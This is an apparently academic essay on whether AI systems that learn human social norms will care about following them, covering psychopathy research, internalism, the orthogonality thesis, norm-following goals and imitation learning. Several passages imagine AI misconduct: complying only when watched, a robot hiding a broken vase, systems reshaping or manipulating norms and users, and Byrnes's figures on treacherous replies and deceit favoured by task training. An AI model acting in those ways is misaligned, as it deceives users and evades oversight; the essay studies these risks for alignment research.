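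Psychopaths may also make the usual moral judgments for different reasons. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, point out that someone can reject pushing the man off the footbridge because he imagines the man's terror, or just because he knows that people forbid deliberate harm. They cite brain studies in which highly psychopathic people seemed to rely more on abstract reasoning. Sackris shows that brain studies of psychopathy often contradict one another, so this is only a possibility. If it is correct, a psychopath may judge familiar cases well but go wrong on new ones, where he has no remembered rule to apply.

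A modest form of the first premise holds. Psychopaths show no large gap in moral knowledge, and some probably know their culture's norms as well as anyone, but the evidence does not show that this is true of psychopaths in general.

### Whether psychopaths really don't care

Psychopaths break more rules than other people, but this is partly true by definition, because clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly from a person's criminal record, irresponsibility and lack of remorse. Committing a crime also doesn't show that someone is indifferent to the rule against it, since a person with poor impulse control may care about the rule and break it anyway.

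Questionnaires about values give some evidence of weaker concern. In a second analysis, covering nine samples, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26) and fairness (−.17) when judging an act. The difference for loyalty to one's group was small enough to be due to chance. *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions* (2018), which studied 121 students and 205 local residents, likewise found that people with more of these traits were less concerned about harm and justice, but it found no deficit in their moral judgement. These seem to be two of the unpublished samples that Marshall and colleagues had already included, so the result is not independent support.

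Sackris doubts that a lack of feeling could affect only morality. If emotion helps people make decisions in general, he argues, someone with dulled emotions should also have trouble choosing food or clothes. But an emotional deficit can be selective. In a 1997 experiment that Sackris himself describes, Blair and colleagues showed pictures to psychopathic prisoners and measured their skin responses. The prisoners reacted less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth. A person like that could want plenty of things for himself and still be little moved by other people's distress. Byrnes similarly suggests that sociopaths lack Approval Reward.

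Psychopaths also follow many norms. Cleckley called his book *The Mask of Sanity* because his patients could seem entirely normal, and a con man can't succeed without knowing how to behave in company. The second premise is therefore more plausible if it says that some people are not moved to follow norms for their own sake. They comply when it suits them, as Anna does at the red light.

### The amoralist

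Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know a moral norm without caring about it at all. Suppose Nora says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. Internalists hold that she doesn't really believe it is wrong, because a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. Externalists think she may believe it as firmly as she believes that Paris is in France. On their view, motivation comes from something besides the judgement, such as a desire to be a decent person, which Nora lacks.

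Externalists support their view by imagining an amoralist, whom we can call Nora. She uses moral words as skilfully as anyone, agrees with her neighbours about which acts are wrong, gives good reasons and can settle difficult cases. Then she asks why any of this should matter to her. The story doesn't seem contradictory, and if even one such person is possible, strict internalism is false.

Internalists reply that Nora only seems to make moral judgements. In 1952 the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean what others call wrong. Michael Smith, who defended a form of internalism in 1994, compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a machine to name colours correctly. The blind person's answers are always right, but he may not have the same concept of red as people who see it. Smith said much the same about psychopaths.

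Externalists complain that this reply protects internalism from any counterexample, because internalists can always say that an unmoved person did not really make a moral judgment. To avoid this, internalists need a test for moral concepts that doesn't depend on motivation. Blair's task looked like such a test, which helps explain why his result appealed to philosophers. The later findings weaken the internalists' case, since psychopaths do not clearly fail the task.

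Many internalists make a weaker claim, that moral judgement motivates people as long as they are rational. This allows for someone so depressed that she no longer cares about what she knows she should do. It also allows for Nora, as long as she counts as irrational. But classing her as irrational would not protect the people she harms, and a machine that was irrational in the same sense could still plan very effectively.

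The dispute helps separate three ways someone can fail to respond to a moral reason. A man may not notice that a woman objects to what he is doing. He may notice but not realise that her objection is a reason to stop. Or he may realise it and be unmoved. More information about the woman would correct only the first failure. An internalist may doubt that the third ever happens in a pure form, but the woman needs the man to stop in all three cases.

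### Why etiquette is simpler

The dispute about the amoralist hardly matters for etiquette. An anthropologist can understand a village's dress code and describe it correctly without feeling any need to follow it. Internalism doesn't apply to her because it concerns the judgements a person makes on her own behalf, and she has only a true belief about what the villagers expect of one another.

The philosopher Philippa Foot used etiquette to make a related point in 1972. Her example was the rule that one should reply in the third person to an invitation written in the third person. The rule applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense, and people will still say he should have followed it. But it doesn't give him a reason to care. Foot thought moral rules might be similar in this respect, which is far more controversial than her claim about etiquette.

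The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used traffic lights to describe the same difference in 1961. An observer may learn that drivers stop when the light turns red, and predict it as he would predict rain from dark clouds. The drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. The observer could predict both the stopping and the criticism perfectly without accepting the rule.

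When GPT-4.5 estimated how Americans would rate crying on a bus, the test measured an observer's knowledge of this kind. Even a strict internalist can agree that such knowledge doesn't have to motivate anyone. The third step of the argument is therefore better supported for social norms than for morality, and it doesn't depend on the example of psychopaths. An internalist might add that an AI system that made sincere moral judgements would have some motivation to act on them. But then teaching it what people approve of would not be enough to produce those judgements, so its developers would still have to bring about the motivation.

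### Intelligence and goals

The argument's last two steps concern machines and resemble what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It states that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no goal except to calculate more digits of pi.

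A simple model of decision-making shows why this seems possible. Suppose a system chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and *U*(*o*) is how highly the system ranks that outcome. Learning about the world, including its norms, improves the system's estimates of *P*, but nothing in the formula makes *U* change.

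For example, such a system might value only speed and control a robot that fetches bread. Jumping the queue saves 10 minutes, but if the baker refuses to serve the robot, it loses 30 minutes going elsewhere. If the baker refuses half the time, jumping the queue has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 minutes, so the robot waits its turn. Later the system learns that on Tuesdays an assistant runs the shop and turns away only one queue-jumper in ten. The expected value on Tuesdays is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6 minutes, so the robot now waits its turn every day except Tuesday. The system complies less because it has learned more about how the shop enforces its norm.

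The example also shows that capability can produce a kind of compliance. While the robot knew only the baker, understanding the sanction was enough to make it queue. This works as long as people notice breaches and can punish them, which becomes harder if the system can predict better than they can when they will notice and punish.

A strict internalist might object that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. Bostrom answers that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because a system might be superb at planning but lack something else it needs to grasp moral truths fully, much as internalists say of the amoralist.

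The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not about how often capable systems will have goals that conflict with human norms. Developers may well make a system more capable and better behaved in the same round of training. So the argument's conclusion should be only that capability does not guarantee compliance. The fourth premise also describes only a tendency, since in the test across 90 societies, GPT-5.4 tracked cultural differences no better than the older GPT-5.

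### The genie that knows

Some people have thought that a highly intelligent machine would behave well because it would understand what its makers meant. In a version of this argument, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore considered a machine meant to maximise human pleasure that concludes it should put everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine that misunderstood its instructions so badly would misunderstand much else about the world and would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

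The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger replied in 2013 by describing a genie that understands a wish perfectly but does not care what the wisher meant. He argued that a superintelligent system would have an accurate picture of human values, but its own goals might not refer to them. In the formula, human values would appear in *P*, as facts about people, but might be missing from *U*. A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's criticism, explains that such a system would understand its programmers' protests about the drip and recognise that they now thought its goal was a mistake. It would not change its behaviour, because nobody had given it the goal of doing what its programmers wanted.

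This genie differs from the usual picture of a psychopath, who ignores a norm to get what he wants. The genie faithfully pursues the goal people gave it, but that goal is the wrong one.

Bensinger's main objection to simply telling a machine to do what people really mean is that programmers have to set an early system's goals before it can understand that instruction. By the time its successor understands what they meant, it is already pursuing the goals they wrote. If they told the early system to adopt human values once it understood them, they would still have to specify what counts as human values without the later system's help, and that system would follow any mistake in the specification.

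He also expected capability to arrive before good goals. More people were working on capability, and it is useful for almost any purpose. It is also easier to train, because it soon becomes clear whether a plan worked, but there is no comparable feedback on whether the goal was good.

The objection that an AI learns human norms too late for the knowledge to help fits today's language models less well. Bensinger imagined programmers writing down a precise goal for a system that didn't yet understand people. As one critic pointed out, nobody writes such a goal by hand for a language model. The model learns a good deal about human norms in pretraining, before developers start shaping its conduct, so they can use words like "polite" or "honest" and rely on what it has already learned about them.

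Bensinger's distinction between knowing a norm and caring about it still applies. Developers who reward a model for polite replies want it to act on what it knows about politeness, but the same rewards would also strengthen a tendency to say whatever raters like. The two tendencies produce the same replies until raters like something rude or dishonest, and a model that knows exactly what politeness requires could have learned either.

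### Systems without separate desires

The comparison with psychopaths assumes that beliefs and desires are separate, so that a mind's beliefs can be complete while its desires are missing. Byrnes himself has since said that language models differ from people in this respect. A person's beliefs change when the world surprises her. If she laughs in a library and everyone stares, she learns that people there expect quiet. She can't learn from such surprises that she ought to want quiet, and she may still want to laugh.

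A pretrained language model has no obvious counterpart to the division between knowing a norm and caring about it. When it continues a story about a considerate woman in a library, what it has learned about libraries also leads it to write that she whispers. Nobody added a desire for quiet, and the model doesn't first identify the norm and then choose whether she obeys it. If a system's conduct comes directly from its predictions of how people behave, "it knows but doesn't care" may not describe it well, and we can infer little from the human evidence about what it will do.

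A model that has learned that people should be quiet in a library can use that knowledge to continue a story about a man who shouts there. It has learned how considerate people, bullies and con men behave, and it can't act like all of them at once. Something, such as the prompt, the post-training or the text so far, has to determine which pattern appears when the model acts for a user. That influence plays part of the role that desires play in people, even if it isn't a separate part of the model. So a system may not follow a norm it knows, and tests do find systems breaking norms they can state correctly.

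## Wanting to follow a culture's norms, whatever they are

Even if developers could give an AI system any motivation they liked, they would still have to decide exactly what it should want. In his exchange with van Merwijk, Byrnes described two AGIs that might behave identically in London today. One wants to follow London's cultural norms, whatever they are. The other wants to follow 500 particular rules, such as speaking English, avoiding public nudity and not licking strangers. It believes these rules are London's norms, but it would follow them even if they weren't.

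Philosophers use two Latin terms for this difference. Someone wants a thing *de dicto* when she wants whatever fits a description, and *de re* when she wants the particular thing itself. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, uses the example "I want a sloop". The speaker may want any sloop (*de dicto*) or one particular boat in the harbour (*de re*). In the second case, she might want the boat just as much if it turned out not to be a sloop.

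For the two AGIs, the difference lies in where the description stands:

- Open goal: the system wants that, for every rule, if the rule is one of London's norms, the system follows it.
- Fixed list: for every rule that is one of London's norms, the system wants to follow that rule.

A system with the open goal wants to follow London's norms, whatever they are, so it has a reason to find out what they are. If it has the fixed list instead, it wants to follow the listed rules, and the fact that they are London norms is not part of its goal.

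### A delivery robot with each goal

Suppose two robots carry groceries into people's kitchens in London. One has the goal of following the local norms, whatever they are. The other has a list of 500 rules, including one about wiping its wheels on the mat. Their owner moves both to Tokyo, where people take off their outdoor shoes at the door. The robot with the list wipes its wheels and rolls in, even though it may know that the customers mind.

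The other robot's behavior depends on how its goal is worded. If it wants to follow London's norms, it rolls in too. It adapts only if it wants to follow the norms of wherever it is working. Then it notices the shoes in the hall, works out the rule and puts clean covers on its wheels.

Then an epidemic begins, and customers want their groceries left outside. The robot with the list keeps coming in until somebody edits the list. The robot with the open goal stops once it learns that people's expectations have changed, though it may learn this late or get it wrong.

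The robots find smoke coming from a flat where a man is asleep. Nobody in the city has settled whether a delivery robot may enter uninvited in an emergency. The robot with the list has a rule against entering uninvited, which, taken literally, keeps it outside. The robot with the open goal has no rule to look up, but it has a reason to work out what people would expect, for example from how they would treat a postman who broke in to save someone.

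An open goal also gives a system a reason to ask. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer objects even to covered wheels. If offending her is 20 times as bad as bothering her with a question, going ahead is twice as bad in expectation as asking (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 1), so it asks. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, describes a voter in a similar position, who wants to do what is right about the minimum wage but does not know which vote that is. Because she cares, she looks for information.

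The fixed list also has advantages. Developers can read it and test each rule, and a prankster cannot teach the robot a false norm. The list may be the better choice for a machine with few duties.

### Whether the open goal is already the whole solution

Van Merwijk thought that once developers had built an AGI with the open goal, they would have nothing important left to solve. Its objective would already point to human values, and he regarded creating such an objective as the whole problem. Byrnes replied that the developers would have made great progress without solving value learning, because the AGI could then learn the values itself.

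Van Merwijk and Byrnes disagree partly over what "value learning" means. Van Merwijk's definition includes caring, so a system that cares has already done the main part of it. Byrnes used the term to mean only finding out what people want, and said he was not sure his usage was standard.

They also disagree about how much developers have to do in advance, and Byrnes has a point here. With the open goal, developers do not need to know Tokyo's norms about shoes. Van Merwijk's worry that artificial teaching methods lose information also matters less, since an AGI that wants to get the norms right can make up for a clumsy scoring form by watching people and asking them.

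But van Merwijk is right that success then depends on giving the system the right goal. Training a robot to satisfy customers, like rewarding a language model for polite replies, could produce the wrong motive without anyone noticing. A robot that only wants to avoid complaints may deliver groceries without fault, but hide the pieces if it breaks a vase in an empty flat. Byrnes's distinction clarifies which goal to aim for, but not how to give a system that goal.

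Even with the right goal, a system may struggle to learn the rest by itself. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that a well-motivated system could ask people what they prefer. In an online discussion a few months before Byrnes's exchange with van Merwijk, critics replied that a system must already understand people fairly well to learn from their answers, partly because it has to know which questions are worth asking. A robot shouldn't ask permission to move six centimetres, for example, unless a cat is trapped between it and the wall. Shah compared the system to a woman called Alice who wants to help an alien. She would first learn how the alien's mind works, and be very cautious until she had. He expected her to make mistakes, but not catastrophic ones. This is plausible for etiquette, where mistakes do little harm and people correct them. For more dangerous work, the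 system would need Alice's caution as well as her wish to help.

### Learning what not to do

Shah has also proposed norm-following as a more modest aim than giving AI systems human values. He argues that ordinary research will keep making systems more capable, and that catastrophes happen when a system does not know what *not* to do. Norms are mostly about what not to do. People who hire a cleaner don't put a ban on deliberately smashing vases in the contract, because both sides rely on unstated norms. A system could infer some of these norms from the state of its surroundings. A clean carpet, for example, suggests that people don't walk on it in muddy shoes.

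Norms rule out some actions and leave many others open, so no single course of action follows them best. Shah imagines people deciding where society should go and using norm-following AI systems as tools to get there. He also thinks norms may be easier to learn than values, because people learn their society's norms fairly well but are unsure what their own values are.

Readers of Shah's proposal pointed out that some norms require action, such as helping an injured person in the street, and that doing nothing can also cause harm, as when a robot stops in a doorway and blocks the only way out. They also noted that a system with other goals might obey every prohibition but still pursue those goals in a harmful way that no prohibition covers. Shah thought this very likely if developers hard-coded the norms, but perhaps avoidable if the norms changed as fast as the world did. That counts in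 favour of the open goal of following a culture's norms, whatever they are. He also conceded that it isn't obvious a system can optimise for following norms, which may make the goal hard to combine with current training methods.

### Why behaviour does not define a norm

A system with an open goal needs some idea of what it is looking for. In *Learning Normativity*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that it should not simply look for what people do. Norms come out of a complicated negotiation between people. Their behaviour reveals a lot about those norms, but it also includes mistakes.

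His main example is language. Children hear many mistakes but learn to tell them from correct speech, whereas a model trained only to imitate text learns to make typing errors too. Native speakers recognise mistakes more reliably than they avoid them, and they cannot state most of the rules they follow.

Asking people for rules or approval helps, but this evidence is imperfect too. Dictionaries contain misprints, and people may give worse feedback just before lunch. If a customer calls the robot's behaviour "weird", she may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. Demski therefore wants a system to treat everything people tell it as evidence that it may later reinterpret. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains that a fixed scoring formula is dangerous because it defines exactly what counts as good, when developers meant it only as a rough guide.

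Developers who cannot specify a culture's norms may specify a way of learning them, but they can get that wrong too. If they then have the system learn how to learn, they face the same difficulty again, which leads to a regress. Demski hopes to build a single learner that accepts corrections at all these levels, with no part of it exempt. So far he has a list of requirements and a first mathematical sketch that does not meet all of them.

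Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists have different standards for handling facts. Someone who uses language better than other people meets many separate standards rather than coming closer to one ideal. The same objection applies to a city, since "London's norms" may not refer to one set of rules.

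### Whose norms count

Pubs, mosques and trading floors in London all have their own rules. A more general norm, such as that guests follow their host's customs, often settles which rules apply. An open goal covers these general norms too, but groups sometimes disagree about them. For example, a robot receptionist in a western European office might ask visitors to uncover their faces, as most of the staff expect. A Muslim woman who wears a face veil may feel insulted and think the office should respect her norm.

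If 51% of people favoured a rule and 49% opposed it, a robot that followed the majority would behave badly in the eyes of almost half of them. People can also be wrong about what the majority thinks. In 1996 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that many American students disliked heavy drinking but believed that their friends approved of it, and drank to fit in. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance.

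Heavy drinking could still be a norm among these students by Bicchieri's definition, because they thought their friends expected it. A robot barman that encouraged it would be following the norm, but would also make the norm look more popular than it was. Developers who give an AI the goal of following a culture's norms, whatever they are, can put off finding out what those norms are, but they still have to decide at the start whose expectations count and whether private opinions matter as well as public behaviour.

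### Smith's charge of fetishism

Following norms only because they are norms might seem a poor motive, even if everyone agreed on what the norms were. Michael Smith made a similar complaint about morality in 1994 while arguing against externalism, the view that a moral judgement motivates only with the help of a separate desire.

Lillehammer illustrates Smith's argument with the example of a libertarian whose friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for them. An externalist has to say which desire produced this change. Her old desire to vote for the libertarians cannot have done so, and Smith thought that left only a standing de dicto desire to do whatever is right.

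He found this an implausible picture of good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their children. He called it "a fetish or moral vice" to care only about doing right, and about everything else as a means to it. He drew on Bernard Williams's case of a man who can save either his wife or another person, but not both. If the man has to reflect that morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many".

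Lillehammer replies that a de dicto desire can be useful in a good person. He imagines a woman who is tired of her husband, temporarily indifferent to his feelings and tempted to have an affair. She thinks the affair would be wrong, and her standing desire to do what is right stops her. In another example, a father knows he ought to report his son for murder, although the son will be executed. It would be strange to demand that a good father directly want to send his son to his death.

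Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argued in 1999 that a desire to be moral can exist alongside direct concerns and develop into them. Someone who first helps a stranger because it is right may come to care about the stranger. Carbonell adds that direct desires often change slowly, and that this can be good. A painter who concludes that he must give up his art for a more demanding moral life cannot stop loving painting at will, so his desire to do right has to motivate him in the meantime.

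Carbonell also points out that indirect motivation is fine for a convention. If Americans switched to driving on the left, nobody would expect them to care about the left side for its own sake. But if a driver hit an animal, people would expect her to care about the animal. So Smith's objection hardly matters for a robot's table manners or clean wheels, but it matters more for a robot that avoids knocking over children only because the local norms forbid it.

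The philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2001) accepts much of Svavarsdóttir's reply but objects that she does not explain why anyone ought to have the desire to be moral, so it could be optional, like a taste for clams. For Wallace, a fetish is an interest in something that does not deserve it, and morality itself could be a collective fetish unless it gives people real reasons to act. *Why De Dicto Desires Are Fetishistic* uses his definition to defend Smith's side, while *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* challenges the charge of fetishism. Wallace's worry applies even more clearly to social norms, since some of them plainly do not deserve to be followed.

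### Cruel norms

In a segregated American town, a robot waiter with the goal of following local norms, whatever they were, would have refused to serve black customers in a white restaurant. The better it had learned those norms, the more reliably it would have refused. A robot with a fixed list of norms would have done the same if its developers had copied the local rules into the list.

People sometimes resist such norms because they care directly about the victims. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck needs his affection for Jim to overcome what he has learned to call right, whereas the father in Lillehammer's example needs his desire to do right to overcome his love for his son. Together, the two cases are a good reason to give a system both a desire to do right and a direct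 concern for people, which Carbonell considers complementary in humans. But developers hoped to avoid having to specify values such as direct concern for people, so much of the problem that van Merwijk had in mind comes back.

Developers could instead give an AI the goal of following local norms but add a few fixed prohibitions that override them, such as a ban on helping to injure anyone. This would suit what Bicchieri calls moral rules, which people are supposed to follow whatever others do. Someone would still have to choose the prohibitions, and people in other cultures might resent having them imposed.

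The system's goal could instead be to follow only the norms that people would still accept after learning what everyone privately thinks and whom the norms hurt. This might have helped with segregation. In the 1970s the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict segregation. But the system would have to predict a judgement that nobody has yet made, and people would have trouble checking its prediction. If it were wrong, it could ignore a harmless custom that people cherish.

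### Changing the norms instead of following them

A system that wants its behaviour to match the local norms can change its behaviour or change the norms. The robot in Tokyo could cover its wheels, or it could persuade its customers that dirt from the street is harmless. Either way, it would meet its goal of following their norms, whatever they are. The robot with the fixed list could not meet its goal by persuading people, because its rules stay the same whatever people in Tokyo think.

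How serious this is depends on whether the system's goal covers future violations. A system that tries to minimise its violations over the next ten years has a reason to make the norms laxer, whereas one that checks each action against the norms in force at that moment has no compliance reason to do so. Shah's idea of norms as limits on action fits the second goal better. Even so, the robot also has deliveries to finish, and laxer norms would make that easier.

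A culture's norms forbid some ways of influencing people, such as lying, but they developed among people with ordinary powers of persuasion. One reader of Shah's proposal imagined a norm that encourages everyone to say things that others find interesting. Among people, such a norm only makes conversation less dull. A far more capable system might find words so gripping that they take over the listener's mind, without breaking any rule. Shah agreed that this could be a problem and thought that norms might have to change quickly to keep up with powerful AI. The critics who doubted that a system could just ask people what they prefer imagined a similar case, in which the colours in an ordinary-looking explanatory video happen to hypnotise one viewer.

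If developers froze the norms on the day of release, the system would have no incentive to change them, but it would follow a fixed list rather than whatever the culture's norms become. Developers could instead have it follow the norms as they would have developed without its influence. The rule about deliveries could then change because of the epidemic, but not because of the robot's own campaign. However, it is hard to estimate what people would have thought without the system, especially if millions of them talk to it every day.

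Demski suggests that people should judge how a system reasons as well as what it does. He argues that feedback on results alone cannot eliminate manipulation, but that people can point to examples of good and bad reasoning. They might object to a plan to wear customers down, even if the customers ended up content. This works only if people can see and understand the reasoning.

His mathematical sketch uses a further safeguard called a quantilizer. Instead of choosing the action with the highest score, the system starts from a range of actions that are very probably safe and picks at random from the best few percent. Suppose one in a million of the actions in that range would be catastrophic, and the system picks from the top 1%. Even if all the catastrophic actions are in that top 1%, the chance of picking one is at most

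0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The system would therefore be unlikely to hit on the hypnotic video, whereas a system that always took the highest-scoring action might pick it every time. But the risk adds up. Over 10,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63%. A quantilizer also gives little protection against mild persuasion, which is common among ordinary actions and may be even more common among those with the highest scores.

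## What copying human behaviour passes on

In pretraining, a language model learns to copy the writing of people who mostly followed their own group's norms. If copying people's behaviour also copies whatever makes them comply, imitation may already supply much of the motivation that Byrnes thought was so hard to build. If it copies only the behaviour, a system may stop complying once it has something to gain from breaking the norms.

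### A copy reproduces frequencies

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Developers record what people did in many situations and train a system to predict each action from the situation. The system then performs the action it predicts. Let *s*ᵢ be a recorded situation, *a*ᵢ the action the person took and π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) the probability that the system gave to that action. Training looks for the system with the smallest average loss over all *N* records:

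*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

The loss is small when the system gives a high probability to what the person did. Pretraining minimises the same loss, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

Suppose the records show 1,000 customers arriving at a bakery, and 100 of them jump the queue. If the copy jumps with probability *q*, its average loss is

*L*(*q*) = −0.1 log *q* − 0.9 log(1 − *q*)

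| How often the copy jumps the queue | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Never | infinite |
| 1% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.1/*q* = 0.9/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.1. The same calculation works for any frequency. A copy that never jumped would give zero probability to something that happened 100 times, so training penalises it for behaving better than the customers.

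The frequencies can also depend on who is watching. Suppose half the customers arrive while the baker is facing them, and 2% of these jump the queue. The other half arrive while his back is turned, and 18% of these jump it. A copy that can see the baker will reproduce both figures. It will look afraid of being caught, even if being caught has no consequences for it. Compliance when nobody is watching is the usual test of whether a person has internalised a norm, but when applied to a copy, it mostly measures the behaviour of the people the copy learned from.

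The overall figure of 10% could mean that every customer jumps the queue now and then, or that a tenth of them always do and the rest never do. If the records include each customer's earlier visits, the copy can learn which is true. If a tenth always jump, a copy whose own record shows one jump will almost certainly jump again. Language models are often in this position, because the text so far shows what sort of person is writing, and one rude sentence makes another more likely.

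A clone's behaviour also depends heavily on how developers use it. If it always takes the most probable action, it will never jump this queue and will behave better than the customers. In a town where 60% of people jump, it would jump every time. The loss doesn't distinguish a norm from a habit or a slip, so a clone also copies needless steps, as over-imitating children do.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

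In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, then works out for itself how to achieve them. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to test whether agents could learn how altruistic a cultural group is. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino group to share more.

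Each participant played a chef who had a minute to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second chef, in the other half of the kitchen, had to walk much further for onions and called for help. Participants could leave an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this took time they could have spent on their own soups. They didn't know that a program controlled the other chef.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

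The researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when she dropped it in her own pot or on the shared counter. For each group, a program then started with an initial reward function and trained an agent to score well on it. The program compared the situations the agent and the participants got into, adjusted the reward function to shrink the difference, and repeated these steps. The reward function took in 18 numbers that described the kitchen, such as where the stove was and whether the other chef had an onion.

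An onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's, on a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1. In six new kitchen layouts, the Latino group's reward function still favoured sharing more than the White group's did. A clone that had only learned which moves to make in the old kitchen would have had less information for choosing moves in the new ones.

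Oliveira and colleagues then used these values in a different game, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between keeping its money and giving one unit to a poorer agent. They matched money in this game to onions in the other by hand. The agent with the Latino group's values gave more often. This is weak evidence about culture, because an agent that values the other's holdings at 0.27 should give more than one that values them at 0.08. No people played the donation game, so the agents' choices could not be compared with human behaviour.

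The difference between the groups may not be entirely cultural either. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers name gender as another possible influence on sharing. Participants also earned the same whatever they scored, so they gave up only points by sharing. The study measured how much people shared but not whether they expected one another to share, so it concerns altruism more than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

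In the same experiment, one minute of help also changed what the method treats as a group's values, which is a difficulty for the method. In the second round, participants moved to the far side of the kitchen, and half of them met a chef who gave them onions. When participants returned to the easy side in the third round, those who had received help shared considerably more than before, while the others hardly changed.

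*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general objection. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's reward function stays fixed, so it has trouble with someone who used to prefer rock music and now prefers electronic music. A defender could add "has just received help" to the reward function's inputs. That would preserve the assumption in this case, but only because the researchers already knew what had changed people's behaviour.

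### Inferring a reward function is not adopting it

The agents shared onions because the researchers programmed them to maximise the reward functions they had inferred. The researchers could have used the same reward functions to program the chef on the far side to identify generous players and pester only them. An inferred reward function describes people, and a system can use that description for any purpose, as Bensinger's genie does with its accurate picture of human values.

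An agent that adopts someone's reward function adopts all of it. Even the Latino group's function weights an onion in one's own pot almost four times as heavily as an onion in the other chef's hands, and the agents adopted that preference too. A household robot that inferred its owner's love of cake and adopted it would try to get cake for itself.

The danger is clearer with someone like Anna, who waits at a red light only when a police officer is nearby. A system that copies her behaviour crosses on red as often as she does. Inverse reinforcement learning would probably infer that she likes saving time and dislikes fines. A more capable system with those preferences could work out where the police usually stand and cross on red everywhere else, breaking the rule more often than Anna does.

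Inverse reinforcement learning can also improve on the behaviour it learns from. David follows the rule for its own sake but sometimes crosses by mistake when he is distracted. A clone would repeat his mistakes at the same rate. Inverse reinforcement learning may treat them as noise, in which case an agent with the reward function inferred from David would wait every time.

### Byrnes on copying without wanting to

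Pretraining doesn't involve a reward function, inferred or otherwise. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that it turns observations directly into behaviour, which he calls a "magical transmutation". When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model predict "a" there, and when the model writes, it outputs the letter it predicts. A person who often hears a word can also learn to predict its sound, but to say it she has to send commands to her mouth and throat, which are different from the predicted sound.

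Byrnes thinks people imitate one another because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone he admires does it, and less likely if someone he despises does.

Byrnes also imagines seeing a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that people can stand there, that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. That observer would join the queue only if they wanted ice cream. Most people would also feel drawn to copy Ahmed, or to avoid doing so, depending on what they thought of him. Byrnes attributes that reaction to innate drives such as Approval Reward. A pretrained model can write that a considerate man goes to the back of the queue without having such drives or wanting ice cream.

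So a model can act on human norms without having a human's motive for following them. Byrnes thinks this is why people are mostly right to take language models' kindness at face value, at least in models that had little reinforcement learning. People who are kind in ordinary text are seldom plotting something, and a model that learns to imitate that text picks up the same pattern.

Byrnes uses invented numbers to illustrate how he thinks later training affects the behaviour a model has copied. Suppose 60% of a pretrained model's replies are kind and would stay kind, 1% are kind only until a chance comes to betray the user, and 39% are rude or incoherent. Human raters reward kind replies but cannot tell which of them are treacherous. If training removes all the rude or incoherent replies, about 98.4% of the rest are reliably kind and 1.6% are treacherous. The ratio is still 60 to 1, as it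 was in the text the model copied. Byrnes expects the ratio to get worse when developers later reward success at tasks such as programming, because that training favours whatever works, including deceit.

### The objection from infants

In an online discussion, a reader questioned whether people always imitate because they want to. Infants learn at around 8 to 12 months that objects still exist when out of sight, but they don't seem to choose to learn this because it is useful. Drawing on Heyes's work, the reader suggested that they absorb it from adults who treat objects as permanent, much as they absorb the assumptions built into a language. If children absorb kindness in the same way, people and language models may be more alike than Byrnes thinks.

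Byrnes doubted the example because no child has grown up among adults who thought that hidden objects vanish, so nobody can show that children learn otherwise from adults' behaviour. He cited an experiment in which chicks that had never seen another animal behaved as if hidden objects still existed. He also argued that kindness cannot be an assumption that people simply absorb, because people in every culture know that they could be cruel or dishonest instead, and they choose according to what they want.

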